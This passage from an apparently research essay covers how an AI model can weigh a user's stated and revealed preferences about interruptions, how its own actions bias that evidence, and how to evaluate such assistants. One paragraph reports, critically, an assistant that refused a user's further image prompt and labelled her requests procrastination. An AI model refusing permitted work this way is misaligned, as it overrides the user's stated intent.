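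The dough example suggests a better way to handle the 25% message than any compromise threshold. The assistant could deliver it at the user's next natural break or show it silently at the edge of her screen. Either would disturb her less than an interruption and still leave time to deal with the message if it is urgent. The same idea applies to another example, in which Alice says she wants the shortest flight but has usually bought cheap ones. Her options range from $1 for nine hours to $9 for one hour. Buying any of them would be hard to undo, so the assistant should keep every flight as a possible choice and ask her before buying.

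### When the assistant influences its own evidence

Once the assistant starts acting on a threshold, it affects the choices it learns from. Suppose it holds back every message below 0.40 and records those messages as ones she left. Her behavior will then always seem to confirm 0.40, although she never saw the messages. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies this kind of mistake, where a system is wrong about the options a person had. In its example, a shopper can't properly evaluate a cheaper package and buys one with flashy packaging instead, so the robot concludes that she values the packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot treats her choice as the worst possible one for her true reward and learns the opposite of what she wants.

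The assistant should therefore count only messages she could have acted on, and note whether it had drawn her attention to them. To keep learning about the disagreement region, it could, with her prior agreement, deliver a random tenth of the messages there. If 100 such messages arrive each week and each has a 25% chance of being worth an interruption, she gets ten extra interruptions, about seven or eight of them needless. If her ratio is 1.5, her net loss each week equals that of 3.75 false alarms. If it is 9, she has a net gain equal to avoiding 15 false alarms. An assistant watching for falls shouldn't randomly withhold alerts to learn in the same way.

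The assistant's summaries can influence her statements in a similar way, depending on whether they emphasize missed messages or uninterrupted work. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people judged a medical treatment more favorably when its results were given as survival rates rather than death rates, although the numbers were equivalent. If the assistant treats her next answer as new evidence, it may be measuring the effect of its own emphasis. It should store each statement with whatever it had recently shown her, include both kinds of error in every summary, and sometimes ask about her preferences before showing her a summary. These are proposals, and it's unclear how large either effect would be with messages.

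An assistant can also give a user's past behavior too much weight against what she asks for now. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) describes a user's report about an assistant that refused to write one more image prompt, which the user had called a final attempt. The assistant listed the images the user had already tried that day, pointed out earlier "final" attempts, and described the requests as procrastination. A single report can't show how common this is. Still, if a user says "interrupt me for anything today," the assistant should do so, even if a hundred past decisions suggest she won't like it. The assistant can use her record to set a default, and to ask her later whether she wants to change it.

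### Evaluating the procedure without assuming the answer

The way researchers evaluate an assistant can determine in advance whether stated preferences or behavior counts as correct. Ellis and Huang used people's later choices as the benchmark, which favors behavior. They deliberately didn't tell people this, so that nobody would choose consistently just to make an agent look good. Scoring an assistant by how well it follows instructions would favor stated preferences.

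Simulated users avoid this for one part of the problem, because the researcher decides what they want. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) gave a simulated user hidden preferences, such as avoiding spicy food, and let a model ask questions until its answer satisfied all of them. Success ranged from 32% to 98%, depending on the task and the number of preferences. The models were small and dated from 2024 or earlier, so the design is more useful now than the scores.

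For cost asymmetries, the researcher should give each simulated user a cause for the conflict as well as a preference. All of these users state an asymmetry of 9 but stop at 40%.

| What the researcher plants | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| A ratio of 9 and a belief that 40% messages are 10% likely to be urgent | Correct the belief, then use 0.10 |
| A ratio of 9 and a cost of finding her phone | Use 0.10 when it delivers the message itself |
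| A ratio of 1.5 and a habit of exaggerating | Find out that she would refuse the interruptions that 9 implies |
| No settled ratio | Report a range and let her choose a rule |

The test should include users with no conflict, so an assistant can't score well by questioning everyone. It should also include causes of conflict that the designers didn't plan for, since a procedure will look good if it is tested only on the causes it already lists.

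Simulations can't show which rule serves real people, but a trial could. In randomly ordered weeks, each participant would use assistants that follow her words, follow her habits, compromise between the two, or run the whole procedure. The researchers should report false alarms and misses separately. If one assistant makes fewer of both, it is better however the two are weighted, and nobody has to decide whether the participant's words or habits were right.

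Often, neither assistant will be better under both the stated and the behavioral ratio. Suppose one assistant makes 40 false alarms and 5 misses in a month, and another makes 16 false alarms and 9 misses. The first makes 24 more false alarms but 4 fewer misses, so it is better only if a miss is more than 6 times as bad as a false alarm. If a participant says a miss is 9 times as bad but acts as if it were 1.5 times as bad, the first assistant is better by her stated ratio and the second by her behavior. The researchers should report the threshold of 6 without saying which assistant is better for her.

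The researchers can then ask the user which week she would like to repeat, after showing her all the urgent messages and needless interruptions from each week. The person asking should not know which assistant was which, and should repeat the question a month later. Her answer is another stated preference, with the same weaknesses as the rest, but it's about outcomes she has lived with. If the errors also affected other people, such as a father waiting for help, the researchers should ask them too.
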